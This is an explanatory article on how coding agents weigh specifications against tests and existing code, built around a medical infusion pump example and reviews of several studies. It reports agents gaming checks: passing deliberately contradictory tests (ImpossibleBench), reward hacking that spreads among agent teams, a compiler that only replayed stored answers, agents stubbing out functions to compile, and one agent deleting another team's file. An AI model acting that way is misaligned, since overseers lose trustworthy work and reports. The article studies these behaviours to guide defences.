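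In the cattrs task, the agent reported that its plan violated a strict reading of the requirement. It justified this by saying that the text was ambiguous about overwriting fields and that merging was the simplest implementation. When it reread the requirement, it concluded that new data should reach only the failed fields. The corrected code passed all 69 tests and also kept c's error message, so the agent had not needed to depart from the requirement to get that benefit.

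On DeepSWE, SATISFIX raised the share of tasks solved by an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs. Three existing self-correction methods scored lower. DeCRIM, which breaks the task description into a list of requirements and has the model check its output against each, scored 44.25%, the same as the unmodified agent. Self-Refine, which repeatedly asks the model for feedback on its own work, reached 46.24% while using about twice as many input tokens as SATISFIX, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain SATISFIX's gain.

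SATISFIX also improved two other models' scores on DeepSWE, by about 4 and 6 percentage points. It helped all five models tested on the 51 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Pro. On the full SWE-bench Pro set, GPT-5.6-Luna already solved 91.12% of tasks without SATISFIX, and using it raised the score only to 92.37%.

Wang and Zhang removed parts of the method to find out which mattered, and ran each reduced version once with GPT-5.6-Luna. The table includes only the first run of the full method and of the unmodified agent for comparison.

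| Version | DeepSWE tasks solved |
|---|---|
| SATISFIX in full | 49.6% |
| Without the adviser role | 43.4% |
| Without the second step's recheck | 47.8% |
| Plain self-correction instead of both steps | 44.2% |
| Unmodified agent | 43.4% |

The adviser role appears to provide most of the benefit. When the agent was instead asked directly whether it had decided to handle any requirement differently, the gain disappeared. Plain self-correction repeated the task description to the agent, so a second look at the requirements does not explain the gain. But the benchmark is small. The difference between 49.6% and 43.4% is seven tasks, and repeated runs of the same setup typically varied by about three. Removing the recheck changed the result by only two tasks, which could easily be chance.

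It is also unclear how many failures satisficing causes. GPT-5.6-Luna reported possible satisficing in 61 of the 113 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105, but these counts include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two other AI models labelled the agents' reports, and a researcher settled their disagreements. The labels describe the reports rather than the finished code. The question might also have prompted agents to find departures they would never have made.

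With GPT-5.6-Luna, the unmodified agent solved 47.1% of the tasks with such reports and 40.9% of the others. If satisficing were the main cause of failure, the agent should have done worse on the tasks with reports, so many failures must have other causes. But SATISFIX added 8.6 points on the tasks with reports and only 1.4 on the rest, as one would expect if it works by correcting satisficing.

SATISFIX may work less well when an agent reports many departures. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reported three or more, it solved 44.4% with SATISFIX and 54.2% without it. Wang and Zhang suggest that reopening many decisions at once may help less when the agent has built its plan on them.

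The message from the maintainers is made up, and the researchers did not measure whether it changes how an agent treats later messages. The pump company could make it true. If an agent reports that 30 seconds looks unachievable at low flow, the engineer who signed revision C should hear about it before anyone writes the code.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each explanation suggests a different fix. If rank is the problem, pasting SRS-112 into the task prompt should work better than leaving the agent to open it as a file. An instruction giving the approved specification precedence should also help, since it delegates authority to the document. If imitation is the problem, the agent should do better once somebody has corrected the neighbouring timer, even if the requirement still arrives as a file. If the agent is satisficing, none of these changes is sure to help, because it already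 knows the requirement and has found a reason to depart from it. Asking the agent about departures before it writes code should work better.

The precedence sentence that Xu and Wu tested had a strong effect, but that doesn't show why agents depart from the requirement. The sentence could give the document priority over the code, tell the agent not to copy the old timer, and keep the agent from using a conflict between the sources as an excuse.

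The agent's own explanation may not show why it departed from the requirement either. Suppose it copies the 60-second timer and writes that SRS-112 does not apply to low flow. It may have copied the timer because it believed this, or it may have favoured the timer first and justified it afterwards. Both cases would be satisficing under Wang and Zhang's definition if the agent had also considered a 30-second limit, although imitation would be the underlying cause in the second.

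An experiment could separate the explanations by varying three factors independently. The same requirement would appear either in the prompt or in a file, the neighbouring code would either obey or violate it, and the agent either would or would not have to report departures, giving eight combinations.

The pump company doesn't have to wait for the result, because it can combine the remedies. It can correct the old timer first, put SRS-112 and a precedence rule in the prompt, and ask the agent to list any departures before it starts coding. SATISFIX raised the average cost of a DeepSWE task from $0.64 to $0.90, a trivial increase for medical software. But SATISFIX intervenes only once, so it would miss a departure that begins later, for example when a correct 30-second timer makes the old test fail.

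## What happens when tests disagree with the specification?

A passing test suite is usually a coding agent's clearest sign that it can stop. A single command runs the tests and returns either a pass or a list of failures, whereas the agent has to find a requirements document, interpret it and compare it with the code. The tests can therefore become a second account of what the program must do, one that is much easier to check against.

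This can do harm because many tests record what the program did when they were written, rather than what the current specification requires. Developers use these regression tests to notice unintended changes, but they fail whenever the recorded behaviour changes, even if the change is correct. In the pump project, an agent that reused the 60-second timer for low-flow mode would see every test pass and stop there. An agent that corrected the timer to 30 seconds would see the old test fail and might change the timer back to 60.

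### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents satisfy a test at the expense of an explicit specification. Its tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of reported issues to fix in real projects. A language model altered the tests to contradict the task description in one of two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected result, so that a function that should return 2 for some input must return 3 to pass. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so that the two tests contradict each other.

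For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the known correct solution and on the untouched code, and discarded any altered tests that either version passed. They prompted agents to put the specification first, to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to edit the tests. An agent that followed these instructions would fail every task, so they counted each pass as cheating.

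GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench tasks involved many files and the agents had more tools for them, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the gap.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of these passes. In the one-off version, the altered test may not conflict with any other test, so an agent could read the new value as clarifying a vague task description. The agent would be wrong about which source has authority, but it would not necessarily be trying to get around the task. That explanation doesn't fit the conflicting version, where the tests require two different answers to the same question, which no ordinary program can give. GPT-5 still passed more than half of those tasks. The pump's tests resemble the one-off version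 because only revision C contradicts them.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the simpler tasks. With the looser prompts, GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, even when the prompt asked only for an implementation of the specification and never mentioned passing the tests. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain any test that was inconsistent with the specification, and it lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change of prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

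Agents also cheated less when they could stop and report an error in the task. In the main experiment, an agent whose submission failed received a report of the failed tests and could try again, up to ten times. In a variant, agents could also end the run by submitting a set phrase if they found such an error. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Allowing repeated attempts raised the average success rate across all models from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on conflicting ones.

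Hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored most of the lost performance and still prevented some of the cheating. Having language models review the agents' transcripts afterward was less reliable. They detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to everyday work.

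In these experiments the test was always wrong by design. In real projects the description may be wrong instead. An agent that followed one of the mistaken task descriptions in the first version of SWE-bench Pro would have failed the tests. Neither always trusting the specification nor always trusting the tests would have worked for both benchmarks, but stopping to report the conflict would have, provided somebody was there to answer.

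### How often do current agents cheat?

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now more than a year old. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives current cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, and averages the results. The table lists eight of the models. The rates for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

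| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover much more than conflicts between tests and specifications. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-5's 76% and the 0.8% in the table come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. The table does show that the choice of model matters a great deal and that the best current agents seldom cheat under Gray Swan's conditions.

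The conditions agents work under also affect whether they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Telling agents this comes close to making the tests the authoritative source, and many teams do the same in practice by merging whatever passes.

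Cheating also spread as other precedents do. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94% when the cheat had been accepted, and 34% of agents cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A team that rejects a cheat should also remove it from wherever other agents will read it.

### Tests that cover only part of the specification

A test suite can mislead an agent by leaving things out, even if it never contradicts the specification. The pump's tests might check the blockage alarm and the low-flow mode separately but never check a blockage during low flow.

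*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks built around omissions of this kind. In each, an agent must write a whole system from a specification. The smallest is a reader for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own solution, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can run a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. A second, hidden set combines the same features as a real user would. For a database, separate visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program passes both sets.

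For a program c, the benchmark's measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

Here s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes, and s_test is the share of held-out tests it passes. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and none of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper's abstract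 gives 28). The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so size alone is a poor predictor of the gap on a particular task.

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a query needed them to share information. They call the gap "reward hacking", but it is better understood as the amount by which the visible tests overstate compliance, whatever the cause.

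The clearest exploit came from a run in which a search program repeatedly asked Codex to improve a C compiler and kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program replaced it with a version that only reproduced stored answers to the visible tests. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

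Adding visible tests did not reliably help. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could build the system but lacked feedback, and do little for one that finds the combinations too hard. That means part of the gap reflects difficulty rather than a preference for tests over the specification. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so gaps may be smaller now that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, the Claude and Codex models in the study, have successors.

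### Tests that agents write from existing code

Agents often write tests as well as run them. An agent that adds tests to an old program has to decide what each result should be, and the quickest way to do that is to see what the program does now.

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) studied how much existing code influences a model's judgement of what is correct. They took tests from 24 Java projects and asked four models, all now old, whether the expected result in each test was right. They showed the models either the correct code or a version with a seeded fault. The expected result was correct in both cases, so only the code could change the answer.

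All four models recognised the correct result less often when shown faulty code than when shown correct code. With the fullest prompt, which included the surrounding class and its documentation, DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 55% to 39%, GPT-4o mini's from 60% to 47%, and that of Codestral, a model specialised in code, from 81% to 72%. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini had low rates even with correct code, which suggests that they were poor at judging results in general as well as easily swayed by faulty code. The models also used names as clues to what the developers had intended. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points when the researchers replaced descriptive test and variable names with meaningless ones.

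A mistaken judgement does lasting damage if it ends up in the test suite. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, simulated a developer who submits a faulty change, asks a model to write tests for it and merges everything unchecked. They used 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The project maintainers had accepted all 145, so the researchers treated the resulting code as correct and put faults into it in three steps:

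1. They made small changes to the functions that the pull request had modified, and to related ones, such as replacing a plus with a minus or altering a constant. This produced 60,780 seeded faults.
2. They discarded every fault that the project's own tests caught, because a developer would have noticed it before merging.
3. They kept a remaining fault only if a model that could see both versions managed, within eight attempts, to write a test that told them apart. This removed changes with no visible effect.

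Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the differences between them, but never the correct version. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to get it to pass. The researchers ran each finished test on both the faulty and the correct code and sorted the tests into four classes based on the results.

| Class | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
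|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A fault-enforcing test passes while the fault is present, which makes the faulty behaviour look intended, and fails when somebody fixes the fault, which makes the fix look like a mistake. The pump's old test is now fault-enforcing, although it was right under revision B. In a SciPy example, the seeded fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary function call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

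There were between 3.5 and 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one. Part of this imbalance arises because many test-generation tools accept a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that passes on faulty code can only be weak or fault-enforcing. The fault-revealing tests in the table still failed when the model ran out of turns, so an ordinary tool would have discarded them. Charoosaei and colleagues did not try generating tests without this rule, so their results don't show how much of the imbalance comes from the rule and how much from the model's own tendency to trust the code.

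The team next followed 2,480 pairs of faults and fault-enforcing tests through each project's later pull requests, putting the same fault back into every new version. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the lines that contained the fault. The projects' own tests later caught the fault for 36.3% of the pairs in SciPy, but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas. These results show that wrong tests do not correct themselves, but because the researchers kept putting the faults back, they could not measure how soon a user might have complained.

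In a deliberately harsh final experiment, the researchers let faults accumulate in one program, each with a test that enforced it, until some versions held more than 20. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test that enforced them. The projects' own test suites detected only 14% to 30% of the faults. That range is a minimum, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers could not tell which fault was responsible. Counting those cases as well would raise the range to between 34% and 57%.

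The percentages may not carry over to other settings, because the faults were artificial, Haiku is a small model, and it had no requirement to work from. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that larger models might produce even more fault-enforcing tests because they follow instructions better, but nobody has tested this. Still, the cause looks general, since a tool that takes its expected results from the code will also record the code's faults.

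### Tests that agents write from the requirement

The obvious remedy is to derive the expected result from the requirement without showing the model the code. Ma and Eistv (2026) tried this in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, using ten real bugs from a Java library. For each bug, they worked out the correct behaviour from the developers' fix and wrote it as a plain-language requirement. Five models then wrote oracles from the requirement without seeing the code. The researchers compared these with their own reference oracle and with the program's actual behaviour.

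Four of the five models agreed slightly more with the requirement than with the program. DeepSeek-V3, the best of them, matched the reference oracle in 88.9% of cases and the program in 85.9%. The reference oracle and the program agreed in 95.8% of cases, so the two scores could have differed by at most about four points. The three-point gap therefore means that when the requirement and the program disagreed, DeepSeek-V3 mostly matched the requirement.

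This is encouraging but modest evidence. There were only ten bugs, the models are old, and one of them, Gemma-3n, leaned very slightly the other way. The experiment shows that a model can turn a requirement into a usable oracle, but the models had no code to mislead them, so it doesn't show whether they would stick to the requirement if they saw code that contradicted it.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, tested the remedy on a much larger scale and found a smaller benefit. They collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five models, choosing faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests could expose. They considered a fault triggered if a test's input made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and detected only if the test's oracle also marked the result as wrong.

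Model-written tests triggered 32% to 39% of these faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%. The inputs were often good enough to trigger a fault, but the tests' expected results did not expose it. The researchers had picked the tests to exercise as much of the code as possible, so running more of the program would not have solved the problem.

Hamidi and colleagues then kept the inputs that triggered faults, hid the code and asked a model to write new expected results from the task description. Fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average and, in the best case, from 1% to 28.6%. The improvement appeared only in test suites that the researchers had selected for their ability to catch seeded faults. The tests still missed most of the hard faults, so hiding the code removes one source of error but doesn't make the model reliable at interpreting requirements.

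Hiding the code can also make it harder for a model to work out what a test should check. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) gave two older models tests for 36 recent Java bugs with the expected results removed. They counted a run as a success when the model's new oracle failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. The models succeeded in 41% of runs when they saw only the rest of the test, and in 54% when they also saw the whole faulty class.

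Much of that gain came from tests that would otherwise not have compiled, so the result may conflict less with the other studies than it seems to. The share of tests that compiled rose from 49% to 76% when the models could see the class. Among the tests that compiled, the success rate works out to about 83% without the code and 70% with it. The comparison is rough, because bugs whose tests compile without the class may be easier. Still, it fits the idea that the models needed the code to learn how to call the program, and that faults in the code sometimes misled them about what the program should do.

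Comments in a class can also act as a small specification. In one of the 36 bugs, according to a comment, the code made a "deep copy" of an object, meaning a fully independent one, but the copy still changed along with the original. A model reading the class could see the requirement a few lines above the code that violated it.

A sensible compromise for an agent working on old code is to show it the requirement and the names and inputs of the functions it must call, but withhold their code until it has written down the expected results. A separate verifier could write the tests instead. Either way, the team has to change how it handles new tests that fail. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend reporting such a failure as a possible fault in the code rather than repairing or discarding the test. A test whose expected result comes from SRS-112 will fail on the pump's present timer, and a tool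 that keeps only passing tests would delete the one test that had found the defect.

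## When should existing code win over the specification?

A test derived from SRS-112 is worth keeping when it first fails, because the pump company has decided that revision C takes precedence over the program. Other teams give precedence to the existing code, and some of them are right to do so. The right choice depends largely on what a team wants to happen to undocumented behaviour.

### The specification as the program

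Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, makes the boldest case for the specification. A language model first wrote a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, covering its command line, its use of tools and its handling of errors. Claude Code implemented the specification in a single Python file. Monperrus then gave the same specification to the new agent, which wrote a second agent. With s for the specification and F for the process that turns a specification into a program:

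agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus checked both programs by hand, and both satisfied the specification. If an agent can rebuild the program from the specification at any time, the code is disposable, and engineers should review and preserve the specification instead. Monperrus leaves open whether this works for specifications of 10,000 words or more.

The makers of spec-driven development tools, which produce a spec before an agent writes any code, hold similar views. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler quotes GitHub, which makes Spec Kit, as writing that "maintaining software means evolving specifications", and Tessl as calling specs, rather than code, "the primary artifact". She found that the tools differ a good deal in practice and sorted them into three grades.

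| Grade | What happens to the spec | Tools as of autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | The team writes it before the code, for one task | Kiro, and Spec Kit in practice |
| Spec-anchored | The team keeps it and edits it as the feature changes | Tessl; Spec Kit appears to aim for this |
| Spec-as-source | People edit only the spec, and never touch the code | Tessl, as an experiment |

A spec-first team may not keep a lasting spec that the code could contradict. In a spec-as-source project, code that departs from the spec is wrong by definition. Whether the code or the spec should win is therefore mainly a question for spec-anchored projects. Böckeler found that toolmakers are often vague about how to maintain the spec over time.

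Böckeler's own trials went badly. Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive documents that she would rather have reviewed the code. On one task, its agent wrote notes about the project's existing classes, later mistook those notes for new requirements, and generated the same classes again. Tessl generated different code from the same spec on repeated runs. She was reminded of model-driven development, in which developers generated code from formal models. That older method never caught on for business software, and she worries that spec-as-source could combine its inflexibility with the unpredictability of language models.

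These were one person's trials of early tools, which have probably improved. The variation between generations is harder to dismiss, because code is only disposable if its replacement will do the same job. Monperrus suggests giving the spec to two engineers or two models and adding detail wherever their programs visibly differ. Anything still missing from the spec counts as intentionally undefined. That is reasonable for a new program, but users of an existing program may depend on behaviour that the spec doesn't mention, and regenerating the code could remove it without violating any requirement.

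### The code as the record

Eisele writes in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* (O'Reilly Radar, August 2026) that once a program has behaved the same way for three years, other systems may rely even on its mistakes. By then nobody checks the specification, so the code is the better record of what the software does.

Eisele would still have a team write a short "change brief" before each change, covering the intended outcome, the decisions that need a person, the constraints that differ from today's behaviour and the acceptance tests. After release, the team discards most of the brief and moves whatever must last into a form that tools can enforce, such as database constraints for data rules and access policies for security rules. Someone has to deal with a failed check, but errors in an old design document can remain for years.

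This position is more moderate than its slogan, "Code is the fact", suggests. Eisele accepts that code cannot tell an agent what the next version should do or which regulations apply. He also warns that an agent that treats all existing code as its target will faithfully translate old defects into cleaner code. Before modernizing a program, he sorts its behaviour into four groups:

- Preserve business rules and behaviour that outside parties require.
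- Verify behaviour that seems to be in use but has no clear owner or evidence behind it.
- Redesign logic that exists only because of an obsolete technical constraint.
- Remove dead code, duplicates and confirmed defects.

A developer can't tell from the code alone which group the pump's 60-second timer belongs to. SRS-112 would also be a poor candidate for expiry. If the company turned it into a test and threw away the text, a developer who later found 30 seconds in the test and 60 in the timer would have no approved statement to show which was correct. Eisele himself wants stronger independent evidence and explicit approval where mistakes have serious consequences.

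*Your Agent Has Too Much Context* describes how written specifications caused problems at Kilo, which makes a coding agent. Kilo had a set of files describing how its systems should behave, which helped people review large changes to complex parts such as billing. But the files picked up implementation details and drifted from the code, and one grew to well over a hundred rules. When the agent read three or four files at once, it treated details from one as facts about another. It also followed clauses that had become subtly wrong. When asked why it was so sure of an answer, the agent said it had mixed up two documents.

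Kilo reports no measurements, and an agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence about the cause. The team's diagnosis is still useful because it separates how the software works now, which code and tests show best, from how the team wants it to work, which nobody can infer from the code. The team is also nervous about dropping specifications altogether, because it values being able to ask an agent to confirm that an implementation matches its specification.

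### How often do the documents go stale?

The case for following the code over the specification would be stronger if documents were usually wrong. The figures on how often they are wrong mostly concern instruction files, and are less alarming than they first appear.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied private repositories from 27 companies and found that 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed. That count includes prompt templates and definitions of specialised agents as well as main instruction files, which may explain why *Agent READMEs* found that most files do change. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that 24 of 100 AGENTS.md files had only one commit, although work had continued in all 24 projects.

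An instruction file that nobody edits can still be correct. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched instruction files for names of functions, files and other code elements that had vanished from the code since a team first committed the file. They found at least one in 23.0% of repositories, but such names made up only 1.27% of the 18,048 references they could check. Of 50 that they inspected by hand, 32 were out of date. The method missed references that developers had added in later edits, so they treat 23.0% as a sign that such checks work rather than as a precise rate.

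*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* separates two kinds of statement that other studies lump together. The first kind describes where things are. An estimated 2.2% of 41,090 claims about files and folders were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which are written for people. Developers fixed 61% of the claims that became stale when code moved, usually in the same commit as the move.

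The second kind specifies which parts of a program may use which others. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all of these stayed broken. The study attributes this to the rules often describing the architecture a team wants. The claims about paths, by contrast, describe the code as it is. Xu and Wu recommend that toolmakers tell every agent to put existing code ahead of the instruction file. That would fix the problem with paths but lead to more broken rules, because an agent would treat each old violation as permission for another.

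Stale paths do cause some problems. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real projects and had two models try to fix 22 bugs, in 732 runs. One instruction gave a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents ran the command in 78 of 80 runs. It found no tests, but the shell often reported success because agents piped the output through another command. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the fix tested nothing.

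The agents recovered and fixed the bug in nearly every run, though Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls. Correcting the line removed the wasted work. Deleting it did not help Sonnet much, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. None of the agents corrected the instruction file, so the next session would hit the same problem. Busy teams overlook such lines too. Xu and Wu found that, for 24 days, a file in the Codex CLI repository contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

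### When the old program is the requirement

When developers port a program to another language, they usually want it to behave the same as before. The specification then amounts to "do what the old program does". No document describes that behavior completely, so the old program becomes the test oracle.

Developers can use it in two ways. For a characterization test, they run the old program on an input x and record its output as the expected result, so in the pair (x, o), o is P_old(x). This is the same procedure that produced fault-enforcing tests in Charoosaei and colleagues' study. It is legitimate here because the team has chosen the old program as its authority. Differential testing skips the recording and runs both programs on the same input to check that

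P_new(x) = P_old(x)

Developers don't have to know the right answer in advance, so they can use as many inputs as they like, including real traffic. But they have to control anything that varies between runs, such as the time or random numbers. Neither method can show that the old program was right.

For example, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, about 25,000 lines in two weeks. Kling required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and they did so across 52,898 tests of conformance to the JavaScript standard and 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. He also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep, which tested them on scripts outside the test suites. Ladybird (2026) kept a switch for running this comparison and another for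 going back to the C++ version. Willison (2026) considers agent-led work much safer when developers can compare its output with an implementation they already trust.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

A larger port shows how the method handles old bugs. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and has more than 22 million monthly downloads. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. His account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), is unusually frank, though he works for Anthropic, which makes the model and owns Bun.

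Sumner wanted the new code to look like a mechanical translation of the old, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. He and Claude first wrote a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. The guide, as reposted in *Bun (the js runtime) is being vibe-ported from zig to rust* (2026), told agents to mark anything they couldn't translate confidently rather than guess, because "Flagging is better than wrong code." After a trial on three files, about 64 agents at a time worked through all 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for differences from the original, and another applied the corrections.

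The result had about 16,000 compiler errors. When the agents were told to get everything to compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner had the reviewers reject such workarounds. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both versions. On one Linux system, it made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port after 11 days, when every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none was being skipped.

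Even so, 19 known regressions got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, Zig always runs the expression inside an assertion. The Rust version used a form of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so one necessary step ran only in debug builds.

The new version ended up with two bugs from the Zig version, with different results. The old text decoder ignored a stray last byte in certain files. The new one crashed on it, so the team restored the old behavior. The agents also copied an error that could make the program write just past the end of a list. They had temporarily set the size of the list's storage blocks to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the right value, but nobody changed it before the merge. Large projects filled the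 smaller list and triggered the old error, which crashed the new version.

The Rust version of Bun fixes 128 other old bugs that users can still reproduce in the last Zig release, including a memory leak of about 3 MB every time Bun bundled a project. Some disappeared because Rust frees memory automatically, and the team found and fixed others after the merge. One improvement caused a test to fail. The test required an error when the program read data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the data successfully.

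These cases suggest that a port should reproduce known bugs, because a comparison with the old program is only easy to interpret if every difference is a mistake in the port. The team should list the bugs as it finds them and fix them after the port, one at a time, with tests based on the intended behaviour. Kling likewise kept the Rust code close to the C++ and postponed the clean-up until Ladybird could retire the old version. The exception is a bug that could hurt somebody, which the team should fix first. If the pump company's port reproduced the 60-second timer, the timer would pass every comparison, so the company should correct the old program and compare the port with the corrected version.

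### Assigning authority

Neither camp's default works for a whole project. The pump's alarm limits should follow the specification, while file locations should follow the repository, and a port should follow the old program except where somebody has decided otherwise. People therefore have to assign authority separately for each kind of matter. Each assignment needs a revision, because "the specification" could mean B or C, and an owner, because agents work around outdated text without repairing it. The pump company might record its decisions like this:

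| Matter | Authoritative source | Revision | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety behaviour, such as alarm limits | Software requirements specification | C | Engineer who signed it |
| Data format sent to hospital systems | Interface schema | 2.1 | Integration lead |
| Code style and naming | Neighbouring code | Main branch | Development team |
| File locations and test commands | The repository itself | Main branch | Whoever moves them |

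The instruction file would include the table and two rules. If the table assigns a source that contradicts the code or tests, the agent follows that source and reports the contradiction. If the table assigns no source for a conflict, the agent reports the conflicting sources and leaves the decision to a person. The published experiments on precedence rules did not test a table like this, but the agents did follow the simpler rules that were tested.

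The rule works well when the specification is current and the code is wrong. In that case, the agent sets the timer to 30 seconds, corrects the old test and reports both changes. But it cannot derive a limit for low-flow mode from a requirement written before that mode existed, so it asks what the limit should be.

When the code is right and the specification is out of date, following the rule at first produces the wrong result. Suppose the company went back to 60 seconds after a run of false alarms and never reissued the document. The agent will still shorten the timer. The first order is meant for this case, because the report goes to the engineer who signed revision C, and she is likely to remember the false alarms. For safety behaviour, the company should require her answer before it merges the change. IBM describes teams that treat specs as a series of versioned records instead of keeping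 them fully up to date. Under this rule, such a team would have to state which record is in force.

The last kind of disagreement arises when the specification leaves a choice open, such as whether an identifier is a number or text. If hospital systems read the identifier, the agent follows the interface schema. If only the pump's own code uses it, the agent uses the same type as the neighbouring files. Without these rules, the agent would have to ask about a trivial choice.

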